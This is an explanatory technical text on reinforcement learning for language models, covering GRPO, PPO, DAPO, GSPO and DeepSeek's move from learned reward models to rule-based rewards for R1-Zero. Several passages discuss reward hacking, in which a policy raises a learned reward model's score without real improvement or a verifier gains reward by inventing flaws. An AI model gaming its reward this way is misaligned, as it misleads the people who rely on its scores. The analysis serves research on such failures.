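$$A_i^{LOO} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

A baseline leaves the average update unchanged only if it doesn't depend on the answer being judged. Leave-one-out satisfies this, since the samples are independent, as the textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains. GRPO's group mean doesn't quite satisfy it, because the mean includes the answer's own reward. The difference turns out to be harmless. Write $\bar r$ for the group mean. The other rewards add up to $G\bar r - r_i$, so

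$$A_i^{LOO} = r_i - \frac{G\bar r - r_i}{G-1} = \frac{(G-1)r_i - G\bar r + r_i}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

In the group of four, leave-one-out gives $1 - 0 = 1$ for the correct answer and $0 - 1/3 = -0.33$ for each wrong one. Subtracting the group mean gives 0.75 and −0.25, which become the leave-one-out values when multiplied by 4/3. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learning rate can absorb a constant factor like this. With 64 answers, the factor is 64/63, a difference of only 1.6%. The learning rate can't absorb GRPO's division by the standard deviation in the same way, because the standard deviation changes from question to question.

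Before dividing by the standard deviation, GRPO's baseline is equivalent to one that others had published at least five years earlier. DeepSeekMath cites neither Kool's paper nor any other on REINFORCE, so DeepSeek's researchers may have reached it independently by asking what could replace PPO's value model. DeepSeek's own additions were scaling by the standard deviation and combining a group baseline with PPO's clipped ratio. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists leave-one-out REINFORCE, the older method, as a variant of GRPO.

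In February 2024, the same month as DeepSeekMath, a group at the AI company Cohere also proposed dropping PPO's value model. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that language models mostly don't need PPO's elaborate noise reduction. It suits policies that start from random weights, whereas a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its updates are less erratic. They tested this on summarisation and on Anthropic's dialogue data, and used GPT-4 in place of human judges. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

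| Method | Summaries (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Pythia 6.9B) | Dialogue (Llama 7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, 4 samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

The largest gap probably exaggerates PPO's weakness. In the Llama dialogue test, PPO's answers averaged about 17 tokens and leave-one-out's about 61. The PPO run seems to have gone wrong, and better settings might have prevented this. The other two comparisons still favour the simpler methods. Ahmadian and colleagues also found that PPO's clipping was active less than 5% of the time and that removing it, if anything, slightly improved the results.

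### DeepSeek's results

Shao and colleagues applied GRPO to DeepSeekMath-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. They trained it on about 144,000 questions related to two English benchmarks, GSM8K (grade-school problems) and MATH (competition problems), and scored its answers with a learned reward model. Answers could be up to 1,024 tokens long, and $\beta$ was 0.04.

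| Benchmark | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 82.9% | 88.2% |
| MATH | 46.8% | 51.7% |
| MGSM-zh (Chinese) | 73.2% | 79.6% |
| CMATH (Chinese) | 84.6% | 88.8% |

Scores on the Chinese tests rose even though GRPO training used only English questions. But the paper doesn't report a PPO run, so these results show that GRPO worked, not whether PPO would have done as well. The paper does compare GRPO, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, with rejection sampling, which fine-tunes a model on those of its own answers that pass a check. Rejection sampling worked better when the answers came from the current model than from the starting one, and GRPO beat both versions. Unlike rejection sampling, GRPO also makes wrong answers less likely. Scoring every reasoning step instead of only the final result improved GRPO further.

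Shao and colleagues also found that training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy when its answer was chosen by majority vote among several attempts, but not its chance of getting at least one attempt right. They concluded that GRPO had mostly made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, and had not given it new fundamental abilities.

In DeepSeek's later comparison, PPO did much worse than GRPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and nearly as well at $\lambda = 1$. The arithmetic of GAE suggests why. The final surprise, which contains the reward, has a weight of $\lambda^k$ in the advantage of a token $k$ places before the end. At $\lambda = 1$, every token therefore receives the reward at full weight. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the weight is only 0.6% for a token 100 places before the end, so in an answer of several thousand tokens, nearly all of the learning signal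 for early tokens has to come through the value model's forecasts. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that these forecasts are especially hard to get right for long chains of thought, because the model may later revise or contradict what it has written.

Ahmadian and colleagues had already found the same ordering with PPO on a Llama model. Reward was highest at $\lambda = 1$ and fell steadily as $\lambda$ dropped to 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Two teams working on different tasks therefore agree that PPO's default $\lambda$ suits language models badly. A developer with enough memory for a value model could probably have trained a good reasoning model with PPO if they had known to change $\lambda$.

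### The clip setting of 10

The suggested value of PPO's clipping parameter $\epsilon$ is 0.2, but DeepSeek set it to 10 for the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1. The January 2025 preprint didn't give this value. The revised paper does, and its list of contributions credits Zhibin Gou with proposing "a large PPO clipping strategy". It doesn't state the value for R1-Zero.

With $\epsilon = 10$, the clipping interval runs from −9 to 11. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so it never reaches the lower end. PPO's formula clips only at that end when an answer has a negative advantage, so it never clips those answers. For an answer with a positive advantage, clipping removes the gradient once the ratio passes 11. A token that started with a probability of 0.01 can rise to 0.11 before reaching this limit, and a token that started above 1/11, or about 0.09, can never reach it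 because its probability would have to exceed 1.

*DeepSeek-R1* explains that a lower clip ratio would cut off the gradients of many tokens and make the model worse, and that a higher one might make training unstable. Some limit was useful because the policy changed after generating the answers it was trained on. DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time, split them into 16 batches and made one update on each, so the policy had already changed 15 times by the last batch.

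How loose the limit was depends on whether it applied to each token or to the whole answer. The DeepSeekMath formula has a ratio for each token, but the R1 paper, like the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) before it, has one ratio for the whole answer, the product of all its token ratios. For an answer of 10,000 tokens, that product passes 11 if the tokens become just 0.024% likelier on average, so the limit would be quite tight. But DeepSeek describes clipping as cutting off the gradients of individual tokens, which suggests that its code worked token by token and that the published formula is a shorthand.

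DeepSeek took the clipped objective, PPO's best-known feature, but clipping may have had little effect in either R1 or DeepSeekMath. R1's clipping limit was very loose. DeepSeekMath made only one update after each round of sampling, so every probability ratio was 1 and clipping had no effect. GRPO in DeepSeekMath was in effect REINFORCE with a scaled group baseline and a KL penalty.

### Length and difficulty bias

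Liu and colleagues, at Sea AI Lab and two universities in Singapore, found two problems in GRPO's formula. One comes from dividing by the answer's length, $|o_i|$. In the group of four, each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. Spread over 100 tokens, this is −0.0058 per token, but over 1,000 tokens it is only −0.00058. A long wrong answer is therefore penalised less per token than a short one, and the model drifts towards longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, the same division favours shorter ones. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias and traces much of it to the wrong answers. In its experiments, training a model with a simpler method on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training it only on right ones.

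This bias predates DeepSeek's GRPO. Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO for language models and found that all of them divided by the answer's length. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every stretch of text has the same length. Shao and colleagues' version of the PPO formula includes the same factor, $1/|o|$.

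The bias matters for R1-Zero because DeepSeek presents the model's growing answers as a sign that it was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues suggest that the formula may have contributed to this growth. But they also found that correct and incorrect answers both grew about eightfold on 500 MATH problems. From the V3 base model to R1-Zero, the average length of a correct answer rose from 621 to 4,965 characters, and that of an incorrect answer from 1,039 to 8,206. Length bias alone would have made correct answers shorter, so something else must have made them grow. R1-Zero's training may not even have had the bias, since the formula in the R1 paper doesn't divide by length.

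The second problem is that dividing by the standard deviation increases the relative weight of very easy and very hard questions, because the standard deviation is small when nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. If the chance of a correct answer is $p$, the average size of the advantage is $2p(1-p)$ before the division and $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ after it. Before the division, a question that the model solves half the time has 5.3 times as much weight as one it solves 5% of the time. After the division, it has only 2.3 times as much, though questions of medium difficulty still get the most weight.

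*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) estimates the effect on 215,608 mathematics problems, using a Llama model's success rate to measure difficulty. The division raises the share of the training signal that comes from extremely easy or hard problems from 13.9% to 24.7%, and lowers the share from medium ones from 22.8% to 17.5%. These figures are calculated from the formula, not measured in a training run. It is unclear whether the shift does harm, since a developer might want to put extra weight on problems the model rarely solves.

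Liu and colleagues' remedy, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. This leaves PPO's objective with a leave-one-out baseline, up to a constant factor. They compared it with plain GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. Accuracy was similar, but the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave substantially shorter wrong answers, so the main gain was in efficiency. They also used Dr. GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight GPUs. They don't report a plain GRPO run on that model, so the score doesn't show how much the new formula helped.

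### DAPO and GSPO

Researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong had more trouble reproducing DeepSeek's results. In *DAPO* (2025), they report that plain GRPO brought a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model to only 30% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek had reached 47% with the same base model. They suspected that the R1 preprint had left out important details, and they published their own code, data and changes to the algorithm. Adding the changes one after another gave these scores:

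| Training method | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41% |
| + weight all tokens equally | 42% |
| + drop questions with all answers right or all wrong | 50% |

The first and third changes concern the length limit. Without them, correct reasoning cut off at the limit would count as a failure and give the model a misleading signal. The gradual penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches its maximum at 20,480.

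The clipping change is meant to keep the model's answers varied. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before its gradient disappears, while a token at 0.9 can rise freely towards 1, so the model soon wrote nearly identical answers to some questions. The DAPO team raised the upper limit to 0.28 but left the lower one at 0.2, because loosening it too would let the probabilities of unlikely tokens fall to zero. DeepSeek gives the same reason for its clip setting of 10, but the DAPO team's change is much more cautious.

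Weighting all tokens equally removes the length bias within a group. The last change, *dynamic sampling*, replaces the groups that give no signal. The trainer keeps sampling until it has a full batch of questions that the model answered correctly at least once but not every time. Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, eight points, though the size of each gain may depend on the order in which the team added the changes. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) cautions that the extra samples take computing time. The DAPO team found that its model still reached the same performance sooner with dynamic sampling, partly because a few very long answers take up most of the generation time anyway.

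DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. But it keeps GRPO's division by the standard deviation, and it still scored higher than DeepSeek did with the same base model, despite the difficulty bias that this division causes.

A different difficulty arises with mixture-of-experts models, the design that V3 and R1 use. After an update, such a model may send the same token through different parts of the network, and the token's probability can jump for that reason alone. The ratios then fluctuate so much that GRPO training may fail to converge. One workaround, Routing Replay, forces the model to reuse its earlier routes, which takes extra memory and communication. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, replaces the token ratios with a single ratio for the whole answer, their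 geometric mean:

$$s_i = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{|o_i|} \rho_{i,t}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

GSPO weights every token in an answer by $s_i$, the geometric mean of the token ratios. If a correct answer has four tokens with ratios of 2, 0.5, 1 and 1, GRPO would clip the first token and halve the weight of the second. GSPO gives all four tokens the same weight, because $s_i$ is 1. The Qwen team found that GSPO made Routing Replay unnecessary. *HISPO* (2026) argues that GSPO cannot distinguish between the parts of a long chain of thought.

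The new ratio may not be why GSPO works. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) describes an experiment with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen mixture-of-experts model in which the ratio no longer weighted the gradient and was used only to decide which answers to clip. The learning curves mostly overlapped with those of the full method, so the benefit seems to come from clipping whole answers rather than single tokens.

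DeepSeek has also moved towards decisions about whole answers. Besides correcting the KL estimate, *DeepSeek-V3.2* introduces a rule that discards an answer from an update if its advantage is negative and the policy has changed too much since generating it. By contrast, PPO doesn't clip the update for a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely, so the push to make it less likely grows in proportion to the ratio of its new probability to its old one. DeepSeek's rule measures the change against the probabilities recorded by the software that generated the answer, so it also catches cases where that software and the training software compute different probabilities for the same model. DeepSeek found that it stabilised some otherwise unstable training runs.

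## From learned reward models to rule-based rewards

GRPO works with any source of rewards. DeepSeekMath's rewards came from a learned reward model, as InstructGPT's had, while R1-Zero's came from programs that checked its answers. DeepSeek changed the source because a policy that trains for long enough against a learned reward model tends to find answers that the reward model scores too highly. This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its measured reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure. OpenAI researchers studied the effect in a 2022 paper that DeepSeek cites.

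### The over-optimisation curve

Measuring reward hacking directly is expensive because people have to keep judging the policy's answers throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, then used 90,000 of the comparisons to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO on a proxy's scores and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

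The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one, this formula fitted the gold score well:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. With the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gold score changes as follows.

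| Distance $d$ | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 3.1 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 900 | −0.6 |

Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, or 10.3 in this example. The gain falls back to zero when the policy is $e$ (about 2.7) times as far from its starting point as it was at the peak.

A larger reward model delays the decline. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for proxies of every size, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly as the proxies grew. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak to $d = 20.1$ and raises it from 3.1 to 5.0. Training on more comparisons also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the 2022 paper has no explicit law for the amount of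 data.

The KL penalty didn't prevent the decline in these experiments. It only kept the policy from moving as far, much like stopping the training early, and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The researchers caution that this finding may depend on their settings. Without a penalty, $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with a reference model that kept changing, so with a fixed learned reward model it could easily have gone past the peak in gold score.

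Another remedy is to retrain the reward model on the policy's newer answers. Under some simplifying assumptions, dividing training into $k$ equal stretches, with a fresh reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. At $d = 20$ in the example, one retraining halfway through would raise the score from 2.0 to 6.2. But each retraining needs new comparisons and more compute.

The gold model only approximated human judgment, so the experiment does not account for the gold model's own errors. The proxies also shared its architecture, and real reward models may differ from people in other ways. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits methods that train a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgments used as the gold score.

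### Final answers and individual steps

Many mathematics problems have known answers, so a developer can check solutions without a learned judge. In 2022, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems. *Outcome supervision* judges a solution by its final answer, and *process supervision* judges every step. The two gave similar error rates on final answers, but getting the reasoning right required feedback on steps or a reward model that imitated it. Among solutions with correct final answers, their best system reduced the share with faulty reasoning from 14.0% to 3.4%. In one of their set-ups, the model generated many solutions and trained on those whose final number was correct. A published reinforcement-learning method thus used an automatic answer check more than two years before R1.

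OpenAI made the strongest case for process supervision in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 paper by Hunter Lightman and colleagues. Contractors labelled about 800,000 solution steps, and the team trained a *process reward model* (PRM) to predict the labels. They then generated 1,860 solutions to each problem in a sample from the MATH benchmark and used the PRM to select one. The selected solution was correct for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% using an outcome-trained reward model and 69.6% using a majority vote. They didn't use the PRM to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the result shows that PRMs are good at selecting among finished solutions, but not that they stay reliable when a policy is trained to maximize their scores. Shao and colleagues also estimated that about 20% of the labels were incorrect.

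*Math-Shepherd*, from late 2023, removed the need for human labellers. Its lead author, Peiyi Wang, later became one of the two main creators of R1-Zero. The method takes a partly written solution and has a model finish it several times. If six of eight attempts reach the correct answer, the latest step scores 0.75. A more lenient version gives the step a 1 if any attempt succeeds. A PRM then learns to predict these scores. Because the method checks only final answers, a wrong step can score well if the model often recovers from it.

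### Code tests and Tülu 3

Programs can also be checked automatically, by running them. CodeRL, which Salesforce researchers published in 2022, gave a program a reward of −1 if it didn't compile, −0.6 if it crashed, −0.3 if it failed a test and +1 if it passed them all. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used PPO with a reward that combined compiler feedback, two scores for how well the code matched reference code in syntax and meaning, and a KL penalty. *StepCoder*, which researchers outside DeepSeek published in February 2024, used DeepSeek-Coder-Instruct as the starting point for its own method of learning from compiler feedback and for the two earlier methods it was compared with.

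The closest precedent for R1's reward appeared in November 2024, two months before R1. In *Tülu 3*, a project led from the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the approach *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. They kept the usual RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a program that gave 10 points for a correct answer and none for an incorrect one. The 29,946 prompts consisted of 7,473 problems from GSM8K, 7,500 from MATH, and 14,973 instructions with checkable constraints. They trained with PPO, using a value model, a clipping limit of 0.2 and $\lambda = 0.95$.

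| Benchmark | 8B before | 8B after | 70B before | 70B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.3% | 87.6% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| MATH | 42.0% | 43.7% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.1% | 82.4% | 82.6% | 83.2% |
| Average of all tests | 64.4 | 64.8 | 75.9 | 76.0 |

These gains are small next to R1-Zero's, but this was the final training stage for models that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. The standard run used 100,000 sampled answers of up to 2,048 tokens each. R1-Zero started from a base model and trained on about 5.3 million answers of up to 32,768 tokens each, a limit that was later doubled. The team later added a 405-billion-parameter Tülu model, and the same stage raised its MATH score from 59.9% to 67.3%.

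Lambert and colleagues also tried adding a learned reward model's scores to the verifiable reward, but the results were noisier and GSM8K accuracy was lower than with the verifiable reward alone. Over-optimisation still occurred when a program checked the answers. As the policy moved further from its starting point, its average score across all the benchmarks usually fell. Even an accurate check of mathematics answers could provide no incentive to preserve the model's other abilities.

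The Tülu 3 team called RLVR novel but acknowledged that others had already trained models using answer checks for mathematics and feedback from running code. Junxiao Song's rule-based rewards for mathematics were therefore new to DeepSeek but not to the field. There is little reason to think R1 took its reward from Tülu 3, because DeepSeek had already used a purely automatic check with GRPO by August 2024.

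### DeepSeek's changing choice of reward

Shao and colleagues trained a reward model for DeepSeekMath even though they knew the correct answers to the training questions. They built the reward model's training set in the manner of *Math-Shepherd*, with labels that came from checking final answers. They saw an advantage in a reward that could vary in size, because GRPO could then reinforce some answers more strongly than others. GRPO outperformed rejection sampling, which used a rule instead of a reward model, but this doesn't show which reward was better because the algorithms also differed.

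DeepSeekMath's process supervision, which improved its results, sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later steps. Suppose a solution has three steps with normalised rewards of +0.5, −1.0 and +0.2. The tokens in those steps have advantages of −0.3, −0.8 and +0.2 respectively. The first step is sound but has a negative advantage because a bad step followed it, though its advantage is much less negative than the bad step's. Retraining the reward model on the policy's newer answers, mixed with 10% of the older data, also improved results, with most of the gain in the first round.

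In June 2024, DeepSeek again chose a learned reward over a rule, this time after comparing the two. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) used about 40,000 math and code prompts, and every code prompt came with test cases. The compiler could report whether a program passed them all, but some prompts had too few tests to catch many errors. DeepSeek therefore trained a reward model on the compiler's results. It clearly outperformed the raw compiler signal on two in-house sets of programming problems, so DeepSeek used it in all the paper's later experiments.

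Incomplete tests are a serious weakness of rule-based rewards for code. Suppose a faulty program has a 70% chance of passing any one test, independently of the others. It passes three tests 34% of the time, and training then rewards it as if it were correct, but it passes 20 tests less than 0.1% of the time. A reward model can correct some of these errors by learning from many programs what correct code tends to look like. Better tests prevent them directly. When DeepSeek prepared 7,655 competition problems for R1's fine-tuning data, it used an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, to write programs that generated test inputs. DeepSeek then discarded the tests that known correct submissions failed and selected from the rest those that caught known faulty submissions. The Coder-V2 result and R1's return to rules are therefore compatible, because a rule's value depends on how thorough its checks are.

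DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, released in August 2024, avoided the problem by working in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepSeek trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a proof that passed the check and 0 for any other. It had thus combined its algorithm with a fully rule-based reward five months before R1, though only for formal proofs. DeepSeek-V3, released in December, was trained with both rules and a reward model. Rules scored the answers they could check, such as boxed mathematics answers and code that could be run against tests. The reward model compared free-form answers with a reference answer, and also scored tasks with no reference, such as creative writing.

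| Model | Released | Reward for reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | February 2024 | Reward model trained on answer checks |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | June 2024 | Reward model trained on answer checks and compiler results |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | August 2024 | Lean proof checker |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Rules where possible, reward model elsewhere |
| R1-Zero | January 2025 | Rules only |

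### How R1-Zero's answers were scored

R1-Zero's reward had two parts:

$$R_\text{rule} = R_\text{accuracy} + R_\text{format}$$

The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was right. The format reward required the model to put its reasoning between a pair of marker tags, separate from the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* states that the two rewards had equal weight, a detail missing from the January 2025 preprint. The rules covered four kinds of question. No learned reward model, whether outcome-based or process-based, scored the reasoning tasks.

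| Questions | Number | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26,000 | Final answer matches the reference |
| Code | 17,000 | Program passes the test cases |
| Science | 22,000 | Chosen option is correct |
| Logic | 15,000 | Automatic check of a choice or a result |

In mathematics, an answer that matched the reference answer earned a reward of 1, and any other earned 0. The model had to give its answer in a set form, such as inside a box, so that the program could find it. DeepSeek left out problems that ask for a proof, because proofs are hard to check automatically.

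Suppose the model is asked to write 16/64 in lowest terms and produces a group of four answers. DeepSeek doesn't give the size of the format reward, so this example assumes 1 for correct tags and 0 otherwise.

| Answer | Accuracy | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16, gives 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Crosses out the two sixes, gives 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | +1 |
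| Makes a slip in the division, gives 1/8 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Gives 1/4 without the tags | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The second answer is right by luck, since crossing out digits is not a valid way to simplify a fraction, but training reinforces it as strongly as the first. A process reward model might have caught the mistake. Over many problems the invalid method should become less common, because it usually gives a wrong answer, but the rule can't correct flawed methods that rarely affect the result.

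The fourth answer is correct, but its missing tags give it the same low advantage as the wrong answer. This effect disappears once the model always uses the tags, because every answer then gets the same extra point, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the group average. If the fourth answer had included the tags, the advantages would have been +0.58 for each correct answer and −1.73 for the wrong one, the same as with the accuracy reward alone.

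### Why DeepSeek gave up process rewards

DeepSeek's researchers also tried process reward models while developing R1, and they list the attempt among their failures. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

1. It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Labels from models may be poor, and labels from people are too expensive to collect at scale.
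3. A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it takes more resources and complicates the training.

The first two reasons fit the text R1-Zero writes. A grade-school math solution has a few clear steps, but a long chain of thought includes guesses, checks and abandoned approaches. A wrong guess that the model later notices may be useful to the search, so it isn't obvious what score a PRM should give it.

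The paper cites Gao and colleagues for its third reason, but their evidence is too limited to support "inevitably". They studied reward models that scored whole answers to general instructions, and didn't test PRMs or mathematics. In their experiments, answer quality also rose before it fell, so a short run against a learned reward model can be worthwhile. This may explain why process supervision helped DeepSeekMath but not R1. DeepSeekMath's answers were at most 1,024 tokens long, and its policy had already learnt from worked solutions, so it needed to change less than R1-Zero did.

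DeepSeek reports no scores from the failed attempt, so outsiders can't tell how large the problem was or which of the three reasons mattered most. Its researchers say the failure doesn't mean that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models. They also accept that a PRM can usefully rank several finished answers or guide a search, which is consistent with what Lightman and colleagues had found. But they say these benefits didn't justify the extra computing in large-scale reinforcement learning.

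### Tasks that no program can check

Rule-based rewards can't cover free-form writing, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that any dependable reward for it is hard to build. For such tasks, DeepSeek relied on supervised examples with human annotation and ran only a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, because R1's helpfulness reward model proved vulnerable to reward hacking. The paper describes scaling up reinforcement learning on these tasks as an open problem.

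Some questions fall between these extremes because they have a definite answer that can be worded in too many ways for a simple matcher. A language model can grade these by comparing the answer with a reference. DeepSeek found this method fairly resistant to hacking when the answer was a phrase or a sentence, but less suitable for long or open-ended writing. Software-engineering tasks are also checkable, but the checks take so long that DeepSeek made little use of these tasks in R1's reinforcement learning, and R1 improved only modestly on V3 in that area.

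Later researchers have tried to make existing checks more reliable. *Dream-Coder 7B* (2025), which trains a code model with GRPO, keeps only problems with at least five unit tests and drops those that another model solved in all eight of its attempts, since they were too easy to teach much. Others have gone back to learned judgments of reasoning, despite DeepSeek's experience. *ReCode* (2025) trains reward models on pairs of reasoning processes for coding problems and compares the resulting policy with one that receives only outcome and format rewards. DeepSeek's V3.2 still uses rule-based rewards for reasoning tasks, but for general tasks it uses a reward model that writes out its assessment and follows a separate list of criteria for each prompt.

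With DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025, DeepSeek returned to the proofs it had excluded from R1. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, and a proof often has no final answer to check. DeepSeek therefore trained a language model as a verifier, which lists the flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn a high reward by giving the right score but inventing flaws, so a second model checks whether the flaws are real. The verifier supplies the reward for a proof-writing model, which also has to assess its own work honestly.

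The verifier is again a learned reward model, with the risk that the proof writer will learn to exploit its mistakes. DeepSeek responded by improving the verifier as the writer improved, running many automatic checks on each difficult new proof to produce training labels. This resembles the repeated retraining that Gao and colleagues had analysed and that DeepSeek had considered too burdensome for R1. The resulting system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

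## R1-Zero: reinforcement learning without human demonstrations

Rule-based rewards let DeepSeek train R1-Zero without the human rankings that InstructGPT had needed. DeepSeek also skipped InstructGPT's first step, in which the model imitated example answers, and started reinforcement learning from V3's base model. In its January 2025 preprint, DeepSeek called this the first open research to show that reinforcement learning alone could bring out reasoning in a language model. That claim doesn't rule out earlier unpublished work at other companies.

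InstructGPT's example answers showed the model what a good answer looked like and turned a program that continues text into one that responds to questions. Reinforcement learning needs the second effect, because a base model that reacts to a mathematics problem by writing three more problems never earns a reward. DeepSeek used a short prompt instead of example answers. The prompt describes a conversation in which an assistant first thinks through a user's question and then answers it, with tags around each part. The question follows, and the model continues the text. DeepSeek deliberately left out any instruction to check the work or try a particular strategy, so that it could see what the training itself produced.

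Liu and colleagues tested prompts like this on several base models, using 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. Without a prompt, V3's base model answered less often than any of the others, so it was close to a pure text predictor. R1-Zero's prompt made it answer more often. All the models solved some of the problems within eight attempts, so reinforcement learning would have correct answers to reinforce.

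### The training run

In each cycle of training, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 512 questions, and DeepSeek updated the model 16 times using the resulting 8,192 answers. The whole run had 10,400 updates, or 650 cycles.

The published figures for the number of training questions are inconsistent. At 32 questions per update, R1-Zero worked through 332,800 questions, counting repeats. *DeepSeek-R1* says the run made 1.6 passes through the data, which implies about 208,000 different questions. But its table of prompts lists only 80,000 for reasoning, and the text mentions another 8,000 bug-fixing problems. Adding the 78,000 general questions that DeepSeek used for R1 brings the total to only 166,000. The paper's description of the data doesn't explain the difference. R1-Zero may have trained on questions that the table omits. If it had only the 80,000, it worked on each one about four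 times. The preprint said even less about the data, and *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's reasoning, described the data as coming from "unknown sources".

The run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs. The total cost of $294,000, which excludes the base model, breaks down as follows.

| | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Fine-tuning data for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
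| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero therefore took more than two-thirds of the budget, or roughly four cents for each of its 5.3 million training answers, including the cost of the updates.

### Results

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or from between four and five of the 30 problems to about 23. The January preprint gave a lower final score of 71.0%. When R1-Zero answered each problem 64 times and only the most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%, or 26 problems. An early version of OpenAI's o1 scored 74.4% with single answers and 83.3% when the most common answer counted.

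Some of these problems could have been in the base model's training data, which runs to July 2024, several months after the competition. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten consecutive words with a test question or its answer, but acknowledges that this misses paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the Chinese olympiad CNMO 2024, which is a better check because it took place after the data ended.

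The finished DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful comparison. It has the same base model as R1-Zero but went through supervised fine-tuning before its reinforcement learning.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 36.2% | 50.0% |
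| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 86.1% | 46.6% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (preferred answers) | 70.0% | 24.7% |

R1-Zero was much better than V3 at problems like those it had trained on, where a program could check the result. It was much worse at following formatting instructions and at writing answers that a judge would prefer, both of which fine-tuning on examples teaches. DeepSeek had worried that human-written solutions would limit exploration. R1-Zero's scores show that a model can learn to solve hard problems without such solutions, but not that the solutions would have done harm, since V3 also received a different amount of reinforcement learning.

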